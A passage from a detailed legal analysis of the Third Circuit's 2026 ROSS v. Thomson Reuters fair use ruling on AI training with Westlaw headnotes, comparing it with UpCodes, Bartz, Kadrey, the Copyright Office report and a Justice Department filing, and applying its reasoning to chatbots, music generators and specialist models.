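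Only the second row clearly favours ROSS, and *UpCodes* makes it less useful than ROSS suggested. Restrepo held that displaying every word of a work does not rule out fair use, because purpose matters more than whether the copier changed the text. By the same reasoning, showing none of the text does not establish fair use. If UpCodes had used ASTM's standards to train a program that recommended the best current steel for a job, and had sold it to ASTM's customers, nobody would have seen any of the standards' text. But the program would have served much the same purpose as the standards, so UpCodes would have lost the argument that won it the first factor.

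Davies told the judges that ROSS was "a direct competitor, and that's great". He was right that copyright law does not forbid competition, and Restrepo had accepted some overlap between UpCodes and ASTM. But UpCodes could point to a purpose that ASTM's standards did not serve, at least on the evidence so far. Davies could point to much less when Bove asked him what made ROSS's engine different from Westlaw.

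### Are the two rulings consistent?

The Third Circuit's fair use rulings for UpCodes in April and against ROSS in September are consistent. UpCodes copied text that had become law, had to copy it to do its job, and faced little evidence of harm. None of that was true of ROSS. The earlier decision also bound the *ROSS* panel, so the panel could not simply have abandoned it.

The reasoning is harder to reconcile. ASTM and UpCodes both help people in construction comply with technical requirements, and at that level of generality their purposes are the same. Restrepo distinguished them by describing their purposes more specifically. In *ROSS*, the panel relied on the broader purpose of helping people find law. ROSS could fairly ask why UpCodes's purpose was examined more closely than its own.

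A closer look would probably not have changed the result. One test is whether a customer of one product would still need the other for the same task. An engineer who wants the latest specification for a steel pile still needs ASTM, even after reading the old version on UpCodes. A lawyer who wants an opinion saying that a landlord waives a breach by accepting rent can find it through either ROSS or Westlaw. Some lawyers would still want an editor's summary, which ROSS did not provide, so the purposes were not identical, but they differed less than those in *UpCodes*.

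The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* offers another explanation for the tension, that the court got *UpCodes* wrong. The Alliance, which supported Thomson Reuters in the ROSS appeal, argues that *Warhol* requires courts to compare purposes precisely and that a defendant cannot win just by claiming a lofty one. The general warning is sound, and a mission statement alone would have been weak evidence. But UpCodes kept nine outdated standards online because they were still law, which is hard to explain if it was only trying to sell ASTM's product more cheaply.

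In later cases, AI developers will probably cite *UpCodes* for its specific description of purpose, and copyright owners will probably cite *ROSS* for its focus on the finished product. A judge can apply both approaches by asking specifically what users can do with the finished product that they could not do with the original.

Even if Westlaw's headnotes had been law, *UpCodes* might not have saved ROSS. If a state's highest court had adopted the headnotes as official statements of what its cases decided, a website could have justified publishing them much as UpCodes did, because people would have needed to read them to know the law. But ROSS would have struggled to use that justification, because it never showed the headnotes to anyone.

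## How much of the rest of the ruling depends on the finding about purpose?

In 2025 Bibas found that two of the four factors, purpose and market effect, favoured Thomson Reuters, and that the other two, the nature of the headnotes and the amount copied, favoured ROSS. He ruled for Thomson Reuters because he thought market effect mattered most and the nature of the work least. On appeal, the Third Circuit decided the factor on the amount copied against ROSS too, which left ROSS with only a slight advantage on the nature of the headnotes.

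The panel's view of purpose explains much, but not all, of this result. The last column of the table is an estimate of what would have happened if the panel had accepted that training a search engine is a clearly different purpose from summarising the law.

| Factor | Bibas, 2025 | Third Circuit, 2026 | If the purposes had been clearly different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters | Probably ROSS |
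| Nature of the work | ROSS | ROSS, slightly | No change |
| Amount copied | ROSS | Thomson Reuters | Probably ROSS |
| Market effect | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters | Uncertain: ROSS still competed with Westlaw, but lost training fees would hardly count |

### The nature of the headnotes

The second factor concerns the copied work, so it depends very little on what the copier did. Brinsa reports that the panel found this factor slightly favored ROSS because the headnotes were published and largely factual. Publication matters because authors have a particular interest in deciding when a work first appears, as Gerald Ford's publisher had in *Harper & Row*. Factual works get less protection than novels because other people need to reuse facts. Bibas (2025) had reached a similar view, finding the headnotes original but not very creative.

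The nature of the copyrighted work rarely decides a fair use case. ROSS could have gained more from this factor if it had persuaded the panel that headnotes are functional, as Java's declaring code is. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court considered this factor first, and its view that the code was functional also helped Google on the other factors. Calling headnotes "largely factual" concedes much less to ROSS.

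### What share of Westlaw did ROSS copy?

ROSS argued that it had taken only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The percentage depends on which headnotes one counts.

| Headnotes counted | Number | Share of 28 million |
|---|---|---|
| One for each training memo | About 25,000 | 0.089% |
| All those Thomson Reuters accused ROSS of copying | 21,787 | 0.078% |
| Those covered by the ruling | 2,243 | 0.008% |

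ROSS's figure matches the second row. It could have used a figure about ten times smaller, since the appeal covered only the 2,243.

In Brinsa's account, the panel was not persuaded. It concluded that ROSS had taken more than it needed, because the opinions were free and ROSS had no transformative purpose. That last point is Brinsa's paraphrase, and it is a little stronger than the panel's own "minimally transformative, at best". The panel added that each headnote is a complete work in itself.

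One good reason to distrust the percentage is that it shrinks as the owner's collection grows. If ROSS had taken the same 2,243 headnotes from a small publisher with only 10,000, its share would have been 22 per cent, while copying the same sentences and saving the same work. The magazine in *Harper & Row* quoted about 300 words from a manuscript of 200,000, or 0.15 per cent, and still lost. But the Supreme Court thought those words were the heart of the book, and nobody could say that of the headnotes ROSS copied, which ROSS described as interchangeable.

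If each headnote is a separate work, ROSS copied 2,243 whole works, but that doesn't settle the third factor either. Google copied millions of whole books and won, because a search tool that covers only half of a book is not much use. The Supreme Court explained in *Campbell* that the amount a person may copy depends on the purpose of the copying. The first factor therefore affected the third, because without a new purpose to justify the copying, even a small amount looked like too much.

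### What Bibas had counted instead

Bibas had judged the amount copied differently, by how much of the work was "made accessible to a public", as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reported. He took this test from Leval's opinion in the Google Books case. ROSS won the factor because its customers saw no headnotes. On appeal, Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025), a group of ROSS's supporters, defended that ruling and linked it to the first factor.

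Section 107 gives the panel some support because it refers to the portion "used", and ROSS used whole headnotes whether or not it displayed them. Bibas's test also overlaps with the fourth factor, since what the public can read matters mainly because it might replace the original.

But the panel's test also overlaps with the first factor. The panel had already counted the free opinions against ROSS there, as evidence that it copied for ease, and it counted them again on the third factor. If a company had no need to copy anything, any amount is more than it needed, so copying 20 headnotes would fail the test just as copying 2,243 would. Applied this way, the third factor adds hardly any information to the first.

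If ROSS's purpose had been clearly different, it would have had a reasonable argument about how much it copied. A ranking model needs many examples, and Thomson Reuters would have had to explain why 25,000 was excessive. Thomson Reuters could still have pointed to the free judicial opinions as an alternative, but courts did not require Google to show that it needed more than public-domain books to build its search tool.

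### A substitute for Westlaw, or for the headnotes?

Brinsa reports that, on the fourth factor, the panel found ROSS was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. ROSS had argued that the relevant market was the one for headnotes. It did not sell headnotes or show them to anyone, so on that view it had taken no sales. Bibas had treated legal-research platforms as the relevant market because Thomson Reuters sells headnotes as part of a research service.

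Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor who helped write a brief on training and fair use, thought Bibas was wrong to count competition from a product whose output doesn't infringe. "Historically, what we're concerned with is competition from substantially similar works," she told Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*. ROSS's output was judicial opinions, which have no copyright and do not closely resemble headnotes.

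Leval's Google opinion supports her. He imagined a student who needs the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio and finds it in a snippet. The student may no longer want the book, but that lost sale doesn't count for much, because the author does not own the date. Likewise, a lawyer who finds a rule about late rent through ROSS and cancels Westlaw has received nothing that Thomson Reuters owns.

Thomson Reuters can reasonably reply that courts consider the effect of the whole use, and ROSS used the headnotes to build a rival. Courts also consider what would happen if others did the same, as the Supreme Court explained in *Campbell*. If every new legal search company could train on Westlaw's headnotes without paying, Thomson Reuters would have less reason to employ editors to write them. At the hearing, Davies answered for ROSS that copyright is not about protecting markets, according to the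 Third Circuit's transcript. That is true of competition in general, but the fourth factor does require judges to consider the market for the copied work.

Causation is a harder problem for Thomson Reuters. ROSS could have written its questions from the opinions and still competed for the same law firms, so the only customers Westlaw lost because of the copying were those ROSS won by launching sooner or spending less. The fact that ROSS could have used the opinions did most to defeat its justification for copying, but it also makes the harm from the copying look smaller. ROSS would have had trouble making this argument, though. It had the burden of proof and would have had to show that it could have launched at about the same time without the headnotes, while its lawyer was telling the judges that it had been under huge time pressure.

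The finding about purpose affects how courts treat uncertain evidence of harm. In *UpCodes*, Restrepo declined to presume significant harm because he had already found the use transformative. ROSS could not expect the same treatment once the panel had found its purpose highly similar to Westlaw's. Thomson Reuters also had better evidence of harm than ASTM, and Sterne Kessler suggested after the hearing that this difference might make *UpCodes* "a double-edged sword" for ROSS.

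### The market for training data

Bibas's second ground for finding harm was that ROSS's copying could affect a potential market for legal AI training data, whether or not Thomson Reuters had ever sold such data. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), he ruled against ROSS partly because it had not produced enough evidence that no such market could exist. Thomson Reuters defended both grounds on appeal.

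The panel appears to have relied on harm to the training market as well as on its finding of a substitute, though it could have relied on the substitute alone. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) quotes the panel as finding that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing". According to Mills, the panel noted that Thomson Reuters already trained its own products on headnotes, and said that the absence of licences to other companies did not disprove the market. The quotation calls for some caution because Mills's article is unreliable on another case, *Bartz*, which it says the Third Circuit affirmed. But Justia's summary of the ruling also mentions harm to "potential markets".

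Mills goes too far in concluding that AI training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The panel also found direct competition and very little transformation, so it did not have to decide whether lost training fees would defeat fair use without those findings.

The usual objection to counting such fees is that it is circular, because a copyright owner is entitled to a fee only if the use is not fair, which is what the court is trying to decide. Suppose a critic quotes three lines of a poem without paying. The poet could have charged for the quotation and so has lost a fee. If that loss counts as market harm, so does the lost fee for any other unlicensed use, and the fourth factor can never favour a copier.

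Courts limit the problem in two ways. In *Texaco*, the case about photocopied journal articles, the Second Circuit counted lost fees only in markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. The publishers in that case already sold photocopying licences through a clearing house. Courts also refuse to count lost fees for transformative uses, so a songwriter who offers licences for parodies can't claim the fees that parodists didn't pay as market harm.

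Because of the limit on transformative uses, this part of the ruling depends heavily on the first factor. In *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the California judges found training highly transformative, and both refused to count the fees that authors might have charged for it. The Third Circuit panel could count them because it saw little transformation in what ROSS did. If it had agreed with the California judges about purpose, it would have struggled to explain why Thomson Reuters was entitled to the fees.

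Even without that obstacle, the evidence of a market was mixed. Thomson Reuters' own AI search function shows that headnotes are useful for training, but the company was using its own material, not selling it. ROSS's request for a licence is better evidence, because it shows that at least one buyer existed. But Thomson Reuters refused the request, and ROSS could argue that the company did not lose a fee it had refused to collect. An owner may prefer to keep its material for its own product, but then the copying deprives it of its advantage over a rival, which is the harm from substitution again.

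Timing also weakens the evidence. A market that "is rapidly developing" in 2026 may not have been doing so when ROSS made its copies, before the lawsuit of May 2020. The fourth factor covers potential markets, so this doesn't rule the evidence out. But some AI developers have presumably bought licences since then because they feared being sued, and a licence bought for that reason is weak evidence of what the law required.

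Some of Thomson Reuters' supporters did not see these difficulties. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity described the market for training data as already established. Lawrence Spiwak, who runs a policy research centre and also filed a brief, told Jahner that ROSS's conduct was "kinda stealing" because other companies were paying for such data. He thinks courts should treat training rights as a market belonging to the copyright owner, so that they could find harm without examining a model's output. That approach would be simpler to apply, but it assumes that the circularity objection can be answered.

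### Counting competition twice

The panel used ROSS's competition with Westlaw as evidence of a similar purpose and then as evidence of harm. The lack of a new purpose also helped decide the factor on the amount copied, and it allowed the panel to consider the licensing market. The three factors that favoured Thomson Reuters were therefore not independent reasons. They depended mostly on the facts that ROSS sold lawyers a similar service and could have built it without copying.

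*Warhol* treats the two factors as related but distinct. The first concerns whether the new use has a purpose that could make it a substitute, and the fourth concerns whether it actually replaces the original or is likely to. They usually favor the same side, but not always. If ROSS had sold its engine only in a country where Thomson Reuters did not sell Westlaw and had no plans to, its purpose would have been just as similar, but the harm would have been close to nothing. Conversely, a harsh review may ruin a book's sales even though it serves a quite different purpose.

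That is a good argument for having both factors, but a less convincing one for giving competition as much weight as it received in this case, where the same advertisements, prices and departing customers supported both findings. A judge can use a fact under both factors, but it should carry no more weight in the final balance than if it had been used once.

The judges in *Connectix* and *ROSS* both reasoned from the purpose of the copying to its effect on the market, but they reached opposite results. In *Connectix*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that Sony might lose console sales to Connectix's Virtual Game Station. It still called Connectix a legitimate competitor because the program was transformative, and said that copyright gave Sony no monopoly over machines that play its games.

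Connectix's need to copy also explains the difference here. Every rival had to copy Sony's BIOS to build a compatible machine, so nobody could have built one if Sony's lost sales had counted as harm. But rivals can still build search engines from the opinions even if Westlaw's lost customers count as harm. This explanation does mean that a competitor's best protection on the fourth factor comes from a justification that courts normally consider under the first.

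### The public benefit

The Supreme Court said in *Google v. Oracle* that judges may also consider the public benefits that copying is likely to bring and compare them with the owner's losses. Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025) reports that ROSS told the Third Circuit its use of headnotes had "radically promoted scientific progress" and increased access to justice. ROSS also warned that a ruling for Thomson Reuters would stifle new uses of AI, according to Stevens & Lee. In March 2026, it added an argument about national security. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) describes a letter in which ROSS pointed to court filings by the AI company Anthropic against the Defense Department and argued that the government relies heavily on models that need training data.

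None of this changed the result. Montgomery-Reeves noted ROSS's complaint that Thomson Reuters wanted to "squelch innovative AI technology", but treated the dispute as an ordinary copyright case. Bibas had been more specific in 2025, reasoning that judicial opinions are free to everyone and that the public has no right to Thomson Reuters' analysis of them. In 2023, he had wanted a jury to decide whether the public gained more from protecting "a creator or a copier", a phrase Skadden quotes.

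ROSS's argument about access to justice had an obvious weakness, since ROSS charged about as much as Westlaw. It offered some things free, but a person who could not afford a Westlaw subscription usually could not have afforded one from ROSS either. The national security argument had little to do with a search engine for court opinions. It mainly concerned other developers, whose uses a court can judge in their own cases.

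A more basic difficulty is that the benefit has to come from the copying. ROSS's engine may well have been good for lawyers and their clients, but ROSS could have built it from free material, so the copying only made it available sooner. That is a fair reason to discount the benefit, but a court that does so should also discount the harm, because a lawfully built engine would have taken customers from Westlaw too. Both would then be fairly small, and ROSS would probably still have lost, because it had the burden of proof and little else to outweigh the fact that its use was commercial and had a highly similar purpose.

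## How far does the reasoning reach to generative AI?

Montgomery-Reeves opened the Third Circuit's opinion by observing that AI is poised to change how people work, make art and study law. She then noted that ROSS's program was not generative AI, because it "would not create any new expression".

In a footnote, she defined AI for this case as technology that learns a task from examples of inputs paired with outputs. A chatbot fits that definition too, because the language model behind it learns to predict the next word (the output) from the words before it (the input). A chatbot differs more clearly from ROSS's program in what it produces.

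That difference can help or hurt a developer. A system that writes its own text can do many things the copied works cannot, which makes its purpose look new. But it can also write text that serves the same purpose as the copied works, whereas ROSS could say that it gave its customers only public documents. Matthew Sag complained in 2025 that Bibas had set generative AI apart without explaining the distinction. Under the panel's reasoning, courts would ask what the finished product is for with both kinds of AI, but the answer is harder to find when a product has thousands of uses.

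### Where the ruling binds

Federal trial judges in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands must follow the Third Circuit. Judges elsewhere may adopt its reasoning or ignore it, and many of the largest generative AI cases are in New York and California.

Many technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, and a copyright owner can usually sue a company in its state of incorporation. A publisher that likes the ROSS ruling could therefore sue there, although the case might not stay in Delaware. Ziff Davis, which publishes PCMag, sued OpenAI in Delaware in April 2025. A panel of federal judges then sent the case to New York, where Judge Sidney Stein was handling the other copyright suits against OpenAI together.

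Judges who receive a case this way normally follow their own circuit's precedents on questions of federal law. Stein is therefore free to disagree with the Third Circuit, even in a lawsuit that began in Delaware. The case could return to Delaware for trial, but Stein might already have decided fair use by then.

The ruling may still persuade Stein. The Second Circuit, whose decisions bind him, also looked at what a service gave its users when it ruled against TVEyes and the Internet Archive. But he must also follow its Google Books decision, and OpenAI can argue that a language model is even further from an ordinary book than a search index is. In California, the Ninth Circuit decided *Sega* and *Connectix* and does not have to accept the Third Circuit's view that those cases depended on the need to copy.

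### A narrow ruling or a general method?

Before the ruling, Thomson Reuters played down the case's importance for other AI companies, while ROSS emphasized it. Practice Source reported that Thomson Reuters told the Third Circuit in November 2025 that the dispute differed from others involving AI training. According to the Third Circuit's transcript, Davies told the judges in June 2026 that Bibas's decision "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution". Thomson Reuters wanted the judges to see the case as easy, while ROSS wanted them to worry about the consequences of ruling against it.

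Because ROSS lost, copyright owners have reason to prefer a broad reading of the decision and AI developers a narrow one. Within ten days, the Copyright Alliance, which had supported Thomson Reuters, published a broad reading, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). A developer could answer with Thomson Reuters' own statement that its dispute was different.

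On the narrow reading, the panel decided that a company may not copy a competitor's editorial work to build a rival product when it could have used free material instead. Few generative AI companies fit that description. OpenAI, for example, is in a different business from novelists, because it sells a service that answers questions and fixes code and does not publish novels.

On the broad reading, the panel gave judges a method for finding the purpose of any AI training. They should look past the training to the resulting product and compare its purpose with that of the copied work. Brinsa takes both views, warning against treating the opinion as a ruling on ChatGPT but adding that "methods travel further than holdings".

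He is right on both points, though the method is less unfavorable to AI than some copyright owners may hope. He says the panel distinguished Google Books because that search tool had a different purpose from reading. A judge who considers the product as well as the copying can therefore rule for the copier.

Law360 reported that copyright lawyers expected pending AI cases to test the reach of the reasoning almost immediately. Stein's court is an obvious place, since the suits against OpenAI there were approaching summary judgment when the Third Circuit ruled. The authors and newspapers suing OpenAI can cite ROSS to argue that training has no purpose of its own. OpenAI can reply that the panel was comparing two legal-research services.

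### *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

The best-known American rulings on generative AI training are still the two that California trial judges issued in June 2025. Both judges found the training to be fair use, but for somewhat different reasons.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic over the books it had used to train its chatbot, Claude. The company had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Judge Alsup held that the training was fair use but that keeping the pirated books in a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

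Alsup compared Claude to a reader who studies books to learn how to write. The authors did not claim that Claude had given any user a copy of their text, and he said they would have had a different case if it had. They argued that Claude would produce a mass of competing books. Alsup, as quoted by PYMNTS, likened this to complaining that "training schoolchildren to write well" creates competition.

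In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days later, thirteen authors sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. Llama never reproduced more than about 50 words in tests designed to make it recite their books. Chhabria accepted that the use was commercial, since Meta expected generative AI to bring in at least $460 billion over ten years, but Meta still won the first factor.

Chhabria nevertheless rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, because generative AI can let one person produce countless books with little effort and teaching children to write does not. He worried that AI could "flood the market" and leave people with less reason to write. Machine-made biographies, for example, might not hurt Robert Caro's well-known volumes on Lyndon Johnson, but they could hurt lesser-known biographers. Lawyers call this theory market dilution. Chhabria thought it would often defeat fair use,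 but Meta won because the authors suing it had offered almost no evidence of dilution.

The following month, Edward Lee, one of the law professors who supported ROSS on appeal, told a Senate committee that the two judges were right to find a transformative purpose. Lee (2025) also noted that Bibas had called the question difficult. The finding did not fully resolve either lawsuit. Meta still faced a claim that it had distributed pirated books while downloading them through a file-sharing network, as JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* explains.

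| | Purpose that decided the first factor | What users receive | Competition with the copied works |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz* (2025) | To train a model that writes new text | New text; the authors alleged no infringing output | Alsup did not count competition from new, non-infringing books |
| *Kadrey* (2025) | To build a tool for many different tasks | New text; no more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books | Potentially serious, but not proved |
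| *ROSS* (2026) | To build a platform that helps people find law | Passages from public opinions | Direct, and some customers switched |

The three decisions are fairly consistent about purpose. If the Third Circuit panel had compared Llama with a novel, it could easily have agreed with Chhabria that people use the two for different things. Alsup had already distinguished Claude from ROSS's competing search tool.

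The decisions are harder to reconcile on competition. ROSS's output did not infringe anyone's copyright, yet the panel weighed the customers ROSS took from Westlaw against fair use. That approach is closer to Chhabria's view than to Alsup's. Alsup might say that ROSS had built a replacement for one service, whereas Claude helps people write many kinds of things. That distinction weakens if a company trains a model mainly to produce the kind of book it copied.

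Chhabria considered the flood of new books under the fourth factor and still found that the first factor favored Meta. In the Third Circuit, an author could try to use the same evidence under both factors, because the panel treated ROSS's wish to replace Westlaw as evidence of its purpose. A company's internal plan to sell machine-written romances to romance readers would therefore hurt its fair use defense more in Delaware than in Chhabria's court.

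### The Copyright Office's sliding scale

The US Copyright Office had taken an approach similar to the panel's more than a year earlier. In May 2025 it released a pre-publication version of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, its report on generative AI training. The Office said that whether training is transformative depends on what the model can do and how the developer deploys it.

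The Office ranked uses by how transformative they are. A developer has the strongest claim to transformative use when it trains a model for research, or for a closed system whose task cannot replace the copied works. For example, a model trained on novels to filter abusive posts does not provide a substitute for the novels. The claim is weakest when a developer trains a model to produce text or pictures much like those it copied. The Office expected many models to fall between these extremes, though it thought training a general model on a large and varied collection would often be transformative.

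The Office also rejected two arguments that developers often make. The first is that training is non-expressive because the model extracts only statistics. The Office replied that language models learn how writers choose and arrange their words, which is what copyright protects. The second is that a model learns as a person does. The Office replied that people remember books imperfectly and cannot read millions of them and then write at a computer's speed.

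On competition, the Office accepted the theory of market dilution before Chhabria did, though it acknowledged that the theory was untested. It was writing about generative AI in general and had no specific product and work to compare. The report does not bind judges, but they can adopt its reasoning if they find it convincing. President Trump fired the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, a day after the report's release, and sixteen months later his Justice Department took a position much closer to the developers'.

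### The Justice Department's statement

On 1 September 2026, four weeks before the Third Circuit ruled, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) filed a statement of interest in the cases against OpenAI. The federal government uses such statements to give its views on lawsuits to which it is not a party. The department said that the country had "a strong interest" in whether training AI models on written works is fair use, and it urged Judge Stein to hold that such training is fair use.

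The filing appeared to be the federal government's first direct intervention in a case about AI training, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026) reported that the 19-page filing began with the national interest, including AI's importance to national security. The department addressed The New York Times's claims in particular but said its reasoning also applied to the related suits by authors and book publishers.

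The department's main legal argument was that judges should consider training separately from a model's later output. It defined the question as whether copying "at the training stage" is fair, as quoted in Sterne Kessler's *The DOJ Chimes In on Fair Use and AI*. It relied on *Bartz* for its answer, according to Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case*. It disagreed with *Kadrey* about market dilution and called Chhabria's analysis of the fourth factor "deeply flawed", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026).

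ROSS could use this argument because it also wanted judges to focus on the training stage. It pointed the panel to a Justice Department statement, almost certainly this one. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support ROSS's defence, as Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reported.

That reply has some force, because the department was writing about large language models and ROSS had trained a ranking program.

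The department's argument also combines two separate ideas. One is that a judge should not treat training as infringement just because the finished model sometimes reproduces a protected passage. Sag (2026) described the argument in roughly these terms in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* and thought the department had mostly got the law right. A judge can accept this idea and still follow the Third Circuit, because the panel never suggested that ROSS's answers infringed anything.

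The other idea is that a judge should ignore what the model is for. This would conflict with the panel's reasoning and weaken the department's own case. Training a language model looks transformative largely because the finished model can translate, summarise and write code. Judges who ignored those uses would have to explain why adjusting numbers in a computer is a worthwhile new purpose in itself.

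The statement does not bind Stein or any other judge. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the filing had surprised key agencies, so it may not have reflected a settled view within the government. Judges take the government's views seriously, especially on national security, but national security needs bear more on what Congress should do than on whether a chatbot has the same purpose as a newspaper.

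### A chatbot trained on novels

The panel did not consider a general chatbot, a music generator or a specialist generative model. The results suggested here for each are predictions from the panel's reasoning, not law.

Suppose a company copies 100,000 novels to train a general chatbot. People read novels mainly for pleasure, and they use the chatbot to draft letters, check contracts, write code and practise Spanish. Under the panel's approach, the company would probably win the first factor, as Meta did, even though it charges for the service.

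But the chatbot can also write stories, and the *ROSS* decision offers little guidance on a product with several purposes, because ROSS sold one search engine and used the memos for nothing else. A judge could look at the chatbot's main use, which favours the company, or consider storytelling separately, which favours the novelists. *Warhol* gives the novelists some support, because the Supreme Court examined one licence and not everything the foundation did with the portraits.

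Knowing how often people ask the chatbot for fiction would help in judging both the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. If stories made up 2 per cent of a billion requests a day, few people would call the product a story generator, which would help the company's argument about purpose. But the chatbot would still write 20 million stories a day, which would help the novelists' argument about market effect because those stories might reduce the demand for novels.

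The company's plans would matter too. If it advertised the chatbot as a source of endless thrillers, or trained a special version on novels to write them, the purposes would be much closer. The case would be harder if the company trained its chatbot in 2026 and first thought of selling a bedtime-story app in 2028. It may not need to copy the novels again for the app, so the authors would have to show that it had such products in mind when it first copied them.

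If a judge did find the purposes highly similar, the company would need a good reason for copying. The novelists could say that it copied newer novels for convenience, since those published in the United States in 1930 or earlier are now free to use. The company would have a better answer than ROSS did, because novels that old don't show how people talk today, whereas judicial opinions contained the same points of law as Westlaw's headnotes.

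The result could also depend on who sues, so the same training run could be fair use of one owner's work but not of another's. An encyclopedia exists to answer factual questions, which is also one of the main things people use chatbots for. Its publisher could argue that the two have a highly similar purpose, and might point to readers who no longer visit its website. The New York Times probably falls between the novelists and the encyclopedia, because people ask chatbots about the news but also read newspapers for reporting that no chatbot can do.

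### A music generator trained on songs

The ROSS approach poses a much greater legal risk for a music generator. Services such as Suno and Udio produce a finished song from a short written description. If a company trains such a service on recordings of popular songs and sells it to people who want music to listen to, the service entertains them in much the same way as the recordings do.

The Copyright Office used nearly this example. It thought that a developer who trains a model on recordings to make new ones is aiming at the same market as the originals and trying to satisfy the same desire for entertainment. It thought the purpose would be more transformative if the developer used the same kind of model to remove unwanted distortion from recordings.

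The company would say that its songs are new, which is a better argument than any ROSS had about its output, since ROSS created no new expression. But under *Warhol*, new expression is not enough when the purpose stays the same.

Unusually, copyright law lets the owner of a sound recording stop people from copying it but not from making their own recording that sounds just like it. A company that trains AI on recordings could argue that if the law permits imitation, it should permit the copying needed to teach a machine to imitate. Record labels could answer that a human imitator listens to a song without making the copies that training requires. ROSS supports the labels' answer, because the panel ruled against a company whose product did not itself infringe.

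The result could depend on who the company's customers are. Training on recordings to make songs for people's playlists would be the hardest use to defend. A service that made background music for corporate training videos would compete less with hit records, but it would still compete with firms that sell background music, and its copying would be hard to defend if it had trained on their recordings. A program that let a songwriter hear a draft melody played on a cello would have a stronger claim to a new purpose.

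The company may need modern recordings, since the newest ones in the public domain date from 1925, and a model can't learn to make modern pop from music that old. But it can now buy licences. Universal Music settled its lawsuit against Udio with a licensing deal in October 2025, and Warner Music did the same with Suno a month later. The labels would cite these deals to show that a company can license the recordings instead of copying them without permission.

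The Justice Department's statement would not help the company much, because it concerned written works. Music Business Worldwide's *Donald Trump's administration just sided with OpenAI* noted that limit and that the big music companies' cases against Anthropic, Suno and Udio all depend on fair use. The statement is more relevant to the music publishers' suit against Anthropic over song lyrics, because lyrics are written works and Claude is a language model.

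### A specialist model trained on a rival's database

Suppose a publisher sells repair guides to garages. A start-up copies 40,000 of them without permission to train an assistant that tells mechanics, in its own words, how to fix a car. It then sells the assistant to the same garages. This is close to what ROSS did, and a trial judge in Delaware would almost certainly decide the first fair use factor for the publisher.

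The start-up's repair assistant is generative, but that would not help the start-up, because the assistant produces instructions, which are what the guides contain. ROSS could at least claim to offer something different from a headnote. If ROSS had trained a program to write its own headnotes, its purpose would have been closer to Westlaw's.

The start-up's best defence might be that it took only facts, such as how tight a bolt should be, or methods, such as the order in which to remove the parts of an engine. Copyright protects neither. If the start-up had extracted only the bolt settings and typed them into its own table, it might not have infringed, and so might not need fair use. But training a language model normally requires copying whole guides, including the explanations the publisher's writers composed, and the start-up would need fair use to defend that copying.

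The start-up could also try to show that it had no other source. Its staff could take engines apart and write their own instructions, but that might take many years for thousands of car models. Using the carmakers' manuals would be quicker, but they are under copyright too. So the start-up would have a better excuse for copying than ROSS, which had ten million free opinions to work from. A judge might still expect it to buy a licence or write its own instructions.

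The start-up's defence could succeed if it used the same 40,000 guides to train a different product, such as a model that helps insurers spot inflated repair bills. Its customers would then not be buying a way to fix cars. The publisher could still object that it might have sold the insurers a licence. But the insurers would not be using the model in place of the guides, and garages would still need to buy the guides.
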